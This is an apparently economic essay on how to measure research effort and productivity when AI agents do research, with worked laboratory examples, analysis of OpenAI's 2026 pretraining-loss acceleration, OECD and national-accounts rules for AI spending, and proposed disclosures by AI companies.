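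Adjusting the old tools for quality would probably not have changed those results much. Equipment and software make up about 4% of American universities' direct research budgets. Even if all of it had improved as fast as computers did between 1973 and 1988, or about 21 log points a year relative to other prices, effort would have grown only about 0.9 log points a year faster. Over 40 years, that would reduce research productivity by a further 30% or so, compared with the 41-fold fall for the whole economy since the 1930s. The adjustment would be larger in fields that depend heavily on computing.

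In their medical studies, Bloom and colleagues instead counted scientific publications as the input, because research budgets for individual diseases were hard to find, and years of life saved as the output. Between 1975 and 2006, publications on cancer rose 3.5-fold and publications on clinical trials of cancer treatments rose 14-fold. Research productivity fell by a factor of 1.2 by the first count and 4.8 by the second. In these series, a tool that helps scientists write more papers raises measured effort. If someone extended the series to 2026, the recent surge in papers could appear as a large increase in medical research effort and a sharp fall in its productivity.

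Statistical agencies also change their conventions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics treats past research as a form of capital and subtracts its contribution when it calculates productivity growth. Bloom and colleagues added that contribution back to their national figures to measure everything research had achieved. Without this step, an analyst would divide only part of the output of research by research effort.

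Changing the method partway through a series can create a trend where none exists. Suppose a biology laboratory's findings rise by 5% a year for ten years, with a constant budget and constant wages, and the whole gain comes from better tools. For the first five years, a statistician measures effort by wage-deflated spending and reports that research productivity is rising by 5% a year. In the sixth year, she starts adjusting AI and equipment for quality and reports no further growth. Productivity growth in biology then appears to have stopped just as AI arrived, although only the method of counting changed. To avoid this, she could use wage-deflated spending for all ten years or adjust the tools of the first five years for quality as well. The second option requires records of what the old equipment could do, which invoices alone don't provide.

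## How far apart are the measures when applied to the same facts?

Applying every measure to the same set of accounts shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a laboratory employs 300 researchers and pays for experiments and AI workers. A few years later it still has 300 researchers, but it spends twice as much on experiments and almost 17 times as much on AI workers.

| | Start | Later | Change in quantity |
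|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 300 at $200,000 ($60 million) | 300 at $220,000 ($66 million) | None |
| Experiments | $35 million | $70 million | 4 times the operations |
| AI inference | $5 million | $84 million | 33.6 times the operations |
| Total | $100 million | $220 million | |

The price of computing halves, so the number of operations grows by twice the factor that the computing budget does. AI does ten times as much work per operation as it did at the start, and the laboratory's rate of progress doubles.

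### One laboratory, six results

| Measure | Research effort, later ÷ start | Research productivity, later ÷ start |
|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Wage-deflated spending | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Share-weighted index | 3.4 | 0.59 |
| Share-weighted index, with better AI counted | 5.6 | 0.36 |
| Operations | 7.7 | 0.26 |
| Human-equivalent researchers | 31 | 0.06 |

In the first row, the same 300 people produce twice as much progress, so output per researcher doubles. In the second, dividing the budget by the laboratory's own wage gives 500 effective researchers at the start and 1,000 later, so effort doubles along with progress and productivity doesn't change.

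The share-weighted index weights each input's growth by its share of the budget, averaged over the two dates. Experiments grow by 139 log points and have an average share of 33.4%, while inference grows by 351 log points and has an average share of 21.6%. Effort therefore grows by 0.334 × 139 + 0.216 × 351 = 122 log points, or a factor of 3.4. If better AI counts as effort, the tenfold gain in work per operation adds 230 log points to the growth of inference, and effort grows by 172 log points, or a factor of 5.6.

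Spending on computing rises from $40 million to $154 million while the price per operation halves, so the count of operations, which excludes staff, rises to 7.7 times its starting level. The human-equivalent count includes staff but not experiments. If AI did the work of 30 researchers at the start, it later does the work of 30 × 33.6 × 10 = 10,080. With the 300 human researchers included, the total rises from 330 to 10,380.

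The laboratory's director could truthfully tell a funder that the researchers have become twice as productive. An economist using the same accounts could report that research productivity has fallen by 94%. The funder may care more about a simpler figure, progress per dollar, which fell by 9% because spending rose 2.2-fold while progress doubled.

Counting frontier experiments also requires knowing how much the largest models have grown. If training the best model takes 4.5 times as many operations as it did at the start, the laboratory can run 11% fewer frontier experiments, and its productivity per experiment is 2.25 times as high. This gain is even larger than the one measured by headcount.

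### Which assumptions matter most?

Changing one assumption at a time shows where the gaps come from. The next table gives the growth of research effort in each case.

| Measure | As above | AI budget stays at $5 million | AI no better per operation | Price of computing unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Wage-deflated spending | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Share-weighted index | 3.4 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 2.3 |
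| The same, with better AI counted | 5.6 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Operations | 7.7 | 3.8 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Human-equivalent researchers | 31 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 16 |

The growth of the AI budget contributes most to the gap between the measures. If the laboratory had kept spending $5 million a year on AI, the highest result would be less than four times the lowest, even with cheaper computing and far better models. An economist studying a laboratory like that could use almost any of these measures and still get the direction of a large change right.

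The human-equivalent count is the most sensitive to the quality of AI. It also depends on an estimate of how many researchers' work AI did at the start, here 30. For the same laboratory spending, effort rises 4.3-fold if that starting figure is three and almost 170-fold if it is 300.

Adding 10,080 AI researchers to 300 people also assumes that AI can do nearly every research task. If it can do only half of them, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.61 (the baseline in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*), then by that paper's formula the laboratory has the equivalent of about 1,500 researchers instead of 10,380. Effort then rises 4.6-fold, and research productivity falls to 0.44 of its starting level instead of 0.06.

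The index is less sensitive to such guesses, but it depends on which year's shares are used. AI accounts for 5% of the budget at the start and 38% later. Effort grows 1.9-fold with the starting shares and productivity barely changes, while with the later shares effort grows 5.9-fold and productivity falls by two-thirds. If every price and quantity had changed at a steady rate, an index with continually updated shares would have risen 3.0-fold, or 4.6-fold with better AI counted. Averaging the first and last shares is therefore a reasonable shortcut here, but it gives AI too much weight because AI's share stays low for most of the period and then rises quickly.

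### Is the return to AI research still one?

Nobody outside the leading AI companies has accounts as complete as the ones above, so Cunningham and colleagues work with growth rates. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, which makes the return to research ln 3 ÷ ln 3, or 1. Research productivity is a different measure, the pace of progress divided by the level of effort. If efficiency and effort both keep tripling, the return stays at 1 while research productivity falls by two-thirds every year.

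The growth of algorithmic efficiency is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. They also cite estimates of 3-fold a year for the first stage of training, and 3.5-fold and 10-fold for the whole process. If effort triples each year, these four figures give returns of 0.85, 1.0, 1.1 and 2.1.

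The answer can also depend on the size of the training run used to measure the gain. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new model design saves 10% in a run of 10^20 operations but makes a run of 10^25 four times as efficient. If that design were a year's only advance, the return would be 0.09 on the small run and 1.26 on the large one. Davidson expects the effect to be small in practice, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, at scales that change little in between.

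Research effort is even harder to estimate, because the assumed tripling does not account for a 100-fold rise over six months in the share of OpenAI's research computing used for coding.

Suppose AI workers averaged 10% of research spending over those six months. Staff and experimental compute triple each year, so they grow by 55 log points in half a year. The computing behind AI workers grows by about 515 log points, with 461 from the 100-fold rise in its share and 55 from the growth of total computing. Effort then grows by 0.9 × 55 + 0.1 × 515 = 101 log points. Algorithmic efficiency still grows by 55, so the return falls from 1 to 0.54 even though the pace of progress hasn't changed.

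The 10% is an assumption, and the result changes quickly with it:

| AI workers' average share of spending | Growth of effort in six months, log points | Return to research |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 60 | 0.92 |
| 5% | 78 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 101 | 0.54 |
| 20% | 147 | 0.37 |

Anthropic has released a figure that helps narrow the range. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how they allocate their computing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development computing in the week of 13–20 July.

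Suppose OpenAI's share also reached 12% in July, after starting at 0.12% and growing by the same percentage each month. The share would average 2.6% of research computing over the six months, because it was small for most of that time. If computing takes 70% of the budget, that is 1.8% of spending, and the return is 0.87. If Anthropic's 12% also covers experiments that its agents ran, the share to use here is lower and the return is closer to one.

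The average could be 10% of spending only if coding had reached about two-thirds of OpenAI's research computing by July. That seems unlikely, so 0.54 is better read as an illustration of the ratio's sensitivity than as an estimate.

### More chips or the same chips?

Both 0.54 and 0.87 are also based on the assumption that experimental compute kept tripling and that the growth of AI workers was additional to this. But Cunningham and colleagues take the growth of experimental compute from an estimate for all the world's AI chips, which includes the chips that run AI workers. Adding the growth of AI workers to that figure counts some chips twice.

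Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 chips and moves 99 from experiments to AI workers, so that experiments go from 999 chips to 900 and AI workers from one chip to 100. Computing for AI workers has grown 100-fold, but total computing hasn't grown, because the laboratory has the same chips at the same price. With continually updated shares, the index also shows no growth, because the small percentage fall in experiments, a very large input, exactly offsets the 100-fold rise in AI workers, a very small one. If OpenAI's total computing tripled that year and its AI workers took chips from experiments, research effort still tripled and the return is still one.

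A company would probably make such a move because its AI workers had improved, and only a quality adjustment would count that improvement as effort. If AI did ten times as much work per operation by the end of the six months, the adjustment would add 23 log points to effort at an average share of 10%, giving a return of 0.70. At a share of 1.8%, it would add 4 log points, giving a return of 0.93.

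Even a correct fall in the ratio wouldn't prove that research had become less rewarding. In the idea production function Ȧ/A = θA^(−β)I^λ, let g be the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. It changes according to:

growth rate of g = λ × growth of effort − β × g

If g is constant, the left side is zero and the ratio of g to the growth of effort equals the true return, λ/β. When effort suddenly grows faster, g rises only gradually, and the measured ratio is too low until it catches up.

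For example, suppose λ and β are both one, so that the true return is one, and the growth of effort jumps from 110 to 202 log points a year. The measured ratio immediately falls to 0.54. If effort keeps growing at the new rate, within six months progress speeds up from tripling to almost quintupling a year, and the ratio rises to 0.77. Cunningham and colleagues warn that their method relies on steady growth and may fail if AI starts to speed up its own development.

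### Did AI research speed up sevenfold?

In November 2026, OpenAI published data on pretraining that appear to show such an acceleration. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each token that came next. The loss would be 0.69 for a model that gave every correct token a probability of 50%, and zero for a perfect predictor.

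OpenAI tested 13 of its models, from GPT-3.5 onwards, on the same sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability of the correct token rose by about 2% a year at the earlier pace and by 17% a year at the later one.

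Research productivity rose only if effort grew less than 7.1-fold between the two periods, whose midpoints are about two years apart. The next table assumes that growth rates from earlier years continued.

| Measure of effort | Assumed growth | Effort after two years | Productivity after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier experiments | 27% fewer each year | 0.54 times | 13 times |
| Headcount, low estimate | Doubling each year | 4 times | 1.8 times |
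| Wage-deflated computing budget | Budget tripling, wages up 4% a year | 8.3 times | 0.85 times |
| Headcount, high estimate | Tripling each year | 9 times | 0.79 times |
| Operations | 3.3-fold each year | 11 times | 0.65 times |
| Human-equivalent researchers | Staff tripling, and AI now doing as much research as the staff | 18 times | 0.39 times |

Most of the results are below one. Inputs at the leading companies grew so much over two years that even a sevenfold acceleration doesn't necessarily mean research became more productive.

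A comparison over a few months gives the opposite impression. Effort that triples each year grows by about a third in three months, so an analyst who compared the three months before the break with the three months after would find that productivity had risen more than fivefold. Of the measures in the table, only the human-equivalent count could plausibly have jumped as sharply as the pace of progress. If AI work rose 100-fold and the staff stayed the same, total effort would rise at least sevenfold, provided AI had been doing at least 6.6% as much work as the staff beforehand.

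That comparison sets each model against the research effort of the months in which it came out, but the research behind a model can be much older. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI workers. OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Once OpenAI solved the problems, it could apply two years of ordinary human research at once and use the larger supply of chips that had built up.

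If that is right, the break reflects when the results arrived more than how fast researchers found them. Between late 2022 and November 2026, loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year on average, about twice the pace of the first line. Larger training runs would also explain some of the fall, because they lower the loss without any new research. gw presents this account as the default hypothesis, not as established fact.

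There are some doubts about the measurements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that the figures may not correct for this. That change can't explain the break in 2026, since GPT-4o came out in 2024. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artifact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI acknowledges the test sample is small.

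### A different output gives a different answer

Pretraining loss also leaves out a large part of AI research. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little by this measure. An economist who measured output by loss alone would conclude that OpenAI's researchers achieved almost nothing in that time, even though the company developed models that reason through a problem before answering.

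Those gains came largely from reinforcement learning after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, one of the first reasoning models. Their losses were about the same, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. If these are points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the 22-point gap is equivalent to about 30 times as much training compute, because Cunningham and colleagues estimate that 6.5 points correspond to a 2.7-fold increase. The same research effort would then count as almost no progress when measured by loss and a 30-fold gain when measured by capability score.

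In 2026 the two measures of output disagreed in the other direction. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two capability indices show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's researchers suggest that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, so a model that predicts text better may not score much higher on tests. This is a hypothesis from a note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

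An analyst who measures output by capability scores would therefore find that progress continued at its earlier pace. If effort rose ninefold over the two years, research productivity fell by 89% on this measure, and by 21% when output is measured by loss.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's capability scores started rising about twice as fast in 2024 and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Many people attributed the first speedup to reinforcement learning and the second to AI agents that help with research. But each company sped up only once and by a similar factor, so Anthropic may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later. In that case, its faster progress came from a productive idea and is weak evidence of how much work AI was doing. An analyst who attributed the doubling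 to AI workers might count research effort that never existed and miss a real rise in productivity.

### What if training took less computing than outsiders thought?

Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on training compute, because analysts attribute to algorithms any gain in capability that extra compute does not explain. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, and many used "considerably less" than that amount.

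Anthropic said that most Claude models in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the same article, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the company's training compute and that many recent gains came from better algorithms. McCandlish clarified that the figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). A commenter in that thread points out that "most" leaves room for the largest models to have used more.

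If outsiders had overestimated training compute by the same factor every year, their estimates of its growth would still be correct, but an overestimate that grew over time would have hidden some of the algorithmic progress. Suppose an analyst attributes a company's 12-fold gain in a year to a quadrupling of training compute and a tripling of algorithmic efficiency. If training compute only doubled, algorithmic efficiency must have risen sixfold. If research effort tripled over the same year, the return to research is then 1.63 instead of 1.

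The correction is larger if the analyst also used training compute to estimate experimental compute, as Whitfill and Wu did. Experimental compute would then have grown 1.5-fold instead of tripling. With computing at 70% of the budget and a staff that triples, research effort grows by 61 log points instead of 110, and the return is 2.9. The same mistake understates progress and overstates the growth of effort, and both errors lower the estimated return.

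A count of frontier experiments changes too. If the best model took a third as many operations as analysts had assumed, the same chips can run three times as many experiments of that size.

The disclosure is consistent with Anthropic using a lot of computing for research. At $2 per chip-hour and 30% utilization, 10^26 operations on an H100 cost about $190 million. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so a training run of that size would have cost about 2% of that quarter's total. The rest includes the cost of serving customers, running experiments and running AI workers. Anthropic could therefore double the computing it uses for research without training a larger model, and an outsider who tracked only the size of its models would record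 no increase in effort.

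## What would companies and statistical agencies have to record?

Statistical agencies already ask companies, universities and public laboratories what they spend on research and how many people do it. Most agencies follow the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, the international guide to measuring research and development (R&D). Its rules let them record most of the money that a laboratory spends on AI agents, but not how much work the agents do.

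### What research surveys count

A project counts as R&D if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. R&D personnel are the researchers, technicians and other staff who carry out such projects or directly support them. They include a laboratory's own employees and external personnel, such as contractors, who work on its projects.

Agencies count research personnel by headcount and by full-time equivalents. Headcount is the number of people who contributed to research during the year. Full-time equivalents are the hours those people spent on research divided by the hours in a normal working year, so a professor who spends 40% of her time on research counts as 0.4. Neither measure includes AI agents, because they are not people.

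The main measure of national research spending is gross domestic expenditure on R&D, which the OECD defines as all spending on research performed in a country during a given period. It includes current costs, such as pay, materials and services, and capital expenditure, which is spending on assets that a laboratory will use for more than a year. The laboratory reports an asset's full price in the year of purchase.

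That rule can create a false trend. Suppose a laboratory spends $90 million a year on staff and materials, and in the first year also buys $12 million of chips that last four years. It reports $102 million in the first year and $90 million in each of the next three, a fall of 12%, although it does the same research on the same chips throughout. If it rented similar chips for $3 million a year, it would report $93 million every year, correctly showing that its effort had not changed.

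American companies reported $634 billion of R&D in 2021. Software that they bought or built as a capital asset made up 2.5% of the total, and machinery and equipment 3.1%, according to the OECD's *Implications of software development for R&D measurement* (2025), draft guidance that supplements the manual. Companies that rent their software and computing report the fees as current costs, so the capital figures understate how much research depends on computers. Some countries had to revise their figures significantly when questionnaires explicitly mentioned intangible assets such as software, perhaps because companies had been thinking only of physical equipment.

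### Following one purchase

Suppose a drug company spends $10 million on AI agents that design molecules and analyze test results. How the company pays for the agents determines where the money appears.

| What the company does | Research survey | National accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Pays by the token or by the month | Current cost of research | Part of R&D investment, if the company reports it as a research cost |
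| Buys a three-year software license | Capital expenditure on software | Investment in software |
| Buys chips and runs a free model on them | Capital expenditure on equipment | Investment in equipment |
| Pays another firm to do the research with agents | The other firm reports the research | R&D investment by whoever owns the results |
| Uses the agents to write advertisements | Not research | Ordinary business cost |

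The agents do not add to the number of researchers in any of these cases. If the company had hired 50 contractors at $200,000 each for the same work, the survey would have shown 50 more full-time equivalents.

Deciding how much of the $10 million is research can also be difficult. The OECD advises companies to ask whether the whole project is R&D, whether the software work is necessary to it, and whether the software serves any other purpose. Routine code, such as a program that records laboratory data, can count as research if a research project cannot do without it. But if the sales department uses 30% of the agents' tokens, the company should report only $7 million as research. To divide the spending accurately, it must record what each job was for.

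Software accounted for about 43% of American business R&D in 2021, so small differences in how companies classify software work can have large effects on the R&D total. If companies decided that a tenth of this work was ordinary programming, reported R&D would fall by more than 4%, even though the work itself hadn't changed.

### How national accounts turn spending into a quantity

National accounts used to treat research as an expense but now treat it as investment, as the manual's 2015 edition notes. Companies do much of their research for their own use, so that research has no sale price. Statisticians value it at what it cost, then divide that cost by a price index to estimate its quantity.

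The US Bureau of Economic Analysis builds its R&D price index from the cost of research inputs, such as researchers' pay and materials, and then subtracts an allowance for productivity growth. The subtraction makes sense for national accounts, which aim to measure how much research a country produces, but it makes inflation-adjusted R&D grow faster than research effort. If research spending grows by 6% a year and input prices by 3%, effort grows by about 3%. But if the agency allows for productivity growth of 1%, its price index rises by only 2%, and inflation-adjusted R&D grows by about 4%. An economist who used that 4% as the growth of effort would understate the growth of research productivity by one percentage point a year.

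Another difficulty is that AI has no line of its own in the national accounts. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026), a draft paper for a National Bureau of Economic Research conference, treats AI as a combination of software, data and computing power. The accounts already have categories for these, but cloud services make it hard to see who is using them. When a drug company rents AI, the chips and the model appear as assets of the technology companies that own them. National totals are still roughly right, but the drug industry appears to use less capital than it does.

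Bontadini and colleagues argue that the correct way to record fees for rented computing power or AI depends on what the company uses it for. If a company rents computing power to build its own AI model, the fee is part of the cost of an asset and should count as investment. If it rents AI to answer customers' questions, the fee is closer to rent on equipment that someone else owns. Statistical agencies currently tend to record both fees as ordinary business costs.

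The 2025 edition of the System of National Accounts, the international standard, settles some of these cases. It recognizes data as an asset and defines AI. The draft definition that the OECD quotes covers programs that emulate human recognition, reasoning, communication and prediction. Bontadini and colleagues explain that a software license of a year or more now counts as the customer's asset, even if the software runs in the cloud. A long contract for dedicated cloud hardware also counts if the customer bears the operating risk. Paying by the token still creates no asset for the customer. If two laboratories ran the same model on the same type of chip, one under such a contract and the other paying by the token, only the first would record an investment.

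### Why AI's growth barely shows in GDP

Even perfect records of spending would miss most of AI's growth if nobody adjusted them for falling prices. Korinek and McKelvey estimate how much the answer changes with each adjustment:

| American AI production | Growth in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Spending on computing | 145% |
| Computing power | 212% |
| Training and research, adjusted for better algorithms | 782% |
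| Use of finished models, adjusted for quality | 3,798% |
| Training, research and use combined | 2,290% |

If a company sells ten times as much AI work at a tenth of the price, its revenue does not change. Inflation-adjusted GDP should still reflect the increase, but only if the official price index captures the fall in price. GDP also leaves out most AI because it is an input to other companies' products and would otherwise be counted twice.

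Korinek and McKelvey therefore propose a separate measure called AI GDP. They imagine all AI companies and data centers on an island that imports electricity and labor and exports AI services. Training and research count as investment because they create models that the island will use later. For 2025, they add $110 billion of computing for training and research to $164 billion of AI services, then subtract $23 billion for electricity and labor, which gives $251 billion.

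They estimate that American growth would have been two percentage points higher in 2024 and four points higher in 2025 if every improvement in AI had passed directly into final products. They present these figures as an upper bound and do not claim that ordinary GDP is already badly wrong. In a policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they urge agencies to start satellite accounts for AI, detailed tables that accompany GDP without changing it.

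The weakest part of their estimate for measuring research is the division of computing between research and everything else. They assume an equal split because almost no data exist. If training and research took 80% of computing, the same method would give combined growth of 1,385% in 2024 instead of 2,290%.

The 782% figure is also unsuitable as a measure of research effort, because it includes the roughly threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is the output of AI research. The 212% growth in computing power excludes that gain.

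Economists also disagree about how fast AI prices are falling. Bontadini and colleagues built a trial index from 19 releases of leading models between March 2023 and March 2026. They divided each model's price per token by its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index and found that this adjusted price fell by 38.5% a year, with a 95% range of 14% to 56%. Korinek and McKelvey's price for AI of fixed quality falls by 94% a year. If a laboratory spends a steady 10% of its budget on AI and no other price changes, its research effort grows by about 5% a year at the slower rate of decline and 32% at the faster one.

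Much of the gap arises because Korinek and McKelvey track the cheapest model that reaches a given level of performance, while Bontadini and colleagues track the leading models, which stay expensive. Dividing by a capability score is also questionable because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150, so GPT-5 counts as 15% better. If zero were moved to what is now 100, they would score about 30 and 50, and GPT-5 would count as 67% better.

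### What researchers want AI companies to record

AI companies could fill many of these gaps with records they already keep. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes 14 metrics. Research headcount, the distribution of computing, and computing's share of research spending are among the easiest to compile.

A company would report how much computing it uses for each stage of training, for experiments, for testing, for its own AI agents and for customers. If computing for its own agents grows faster than computing for customers, AI is probably taking over more research. If both grow at the same rate, the company may just be expanding. Chan and colleagues suggest that software could label each computing job automatically. They acknowledge that companies may define the categories differently, and that a more efficient model could do the same research with less computing.

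Computing's share of spending is simple to calculate but hard to interpret. Suppose a company spends $300 million on researchers and $700 million on computing, so computing's share is 70%. If chip rents rise by 38%, as they did in the winter of 2025–26, the share rises to 76% even though AI is doing no more of the work. Wasted computing would also raise the share.

Chan and colleagues also propose software that classifies what researchers are doing on their screens. It could show people moving from writing code to checking code that AI wrote, a shift that headcounts don't measure. But it would not record time spent thinking away from a computer, and staff might object to the surveillance.

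Cunningham and colleagues want data that would let economists calculate the return to research. Their requests include:

- staff numbers by seniority, with researchers separate from engineers
- spending on experiments and on AI agents, by field and over time
- total research spending, with a price index that the company builds for its own inputs
- the computing used to train models released since 2024
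- the share of technical advances that AI produced

To build the price index, a company would have to track pay for the same jobs and rent for the same chips over time, rather than average pay and average rent.

They also want experiments, such as a company giving some teams a newer model and others an older one to measure how much the additional capability adds to research. Most existing trials compare working with AI to working without it. A trial that randomly varies staff and computing across teams would be cheaper if AI agents replaced the extra staff, although the result might not apply to people.

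Surveying managers would be even cheaper. To see whether staff and computing are substitutes, an analyst would ask managers how much progress they expect with twice the staff, with twice the computing, and with twice both. The analyst would then multiply the first two answers and compare the result with the third. The next table assumes that computing takes 70% of a cost-minimizing budget and that doubling both inputs doubles research effort.

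| Elasticity of substitution | Effort with twice the staff | Effort with twice the computing | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.18 times | 1.54 times | 1.81 |
| 1 | 1.23 times | 1.62 times | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.26 times | 1.66 times | 2.10 |

A product below two indicates complements, and one above two indicates substitutes. But managers would have to estimate the gains very accurately, because an elasticity of 0.5 implies an 18% gain from extra staff and an elasticity of 2 implies 26%. In METR's first trial, developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. Surveys of managers might reveal a severe bottleneck, but they are unlikely to distinguish a mild one from none.

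### Which figures could companies publish?

Companies have reasons to keep much of this information private. The sensitivity ratings in the next table come from Chan and colleagues.

| Figure | What outsiders have now | Sensitivity | How a company could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research headcount | Estimates from sources such as LinkedIn | Moderate to high | Give researchers product jobs on paper |
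| Computing's share of research spending | Estimates, and accounts from a few listed companies | Moderate | Change the internal price of its own chips |
| Computing by use | Isolated figures from OpenAI and Anthropic | High | Choose a favorable week or category |
| Researchers' time by activity | Occasional surveys | Low to moderate | Use vague categories |

Headcount data are more sensitive if they include salaries or individual performance. How a company distributes its computing shows competitors its resources and strategy, and in 2024 many leading companies stopped publishing even the amount of computing they used for pretraining. European law now requires some disclosure.

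A company can truthfully report different figures for the share of its computing used by AI doing research. Suppose it has 1,000 chips, of which 100 run AI agents, 200 run experiments that the agents started, and 700 run experiments that people started. The share is 10% if the company counts only the chips running agents, and 30% if it also counts the experiments they started. To prevent this ambiguity, the company would have to record what each chip was doing and whether a person or an AI agent started the job.

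When a company uses its own chips, the internal price it chooses affects computing's share of its reported research spending. If it spends $300 million on researchers and uses 100 million chip-hours, computing's share is 40% at $2 an hour and 57% at $4. If companies reported chip-hours by type along with the price, outsiders could apply the same price to every company.

Which way companies might distort their reports depends on who will read them. Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate automation for fear of government intervention, whereas a company seeking investors might prefer to overstate it. Tax relief gives companies a reason to describe ordinary programming as research, and the OECD notes that tax rules and statistical reporting influence each other.

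Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organizations check the figures or run the staff surveys themselves. They also suggest that governments collect the most sensitive data in confidence and publish industry totals. Totals offer limited protection when few companies report, though, because if there are only two, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's.

Companies could reveal less by publishing growth rates instead of totals. To calculate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues need the growth of each input and its share of spending, but not dollar amounts. A company could set its chip-hours and staff hours each to 100 for January 2026 and publish only how they change from there. It would still have to reveal how it divides its budget, but competitors would not learn the budget's size.
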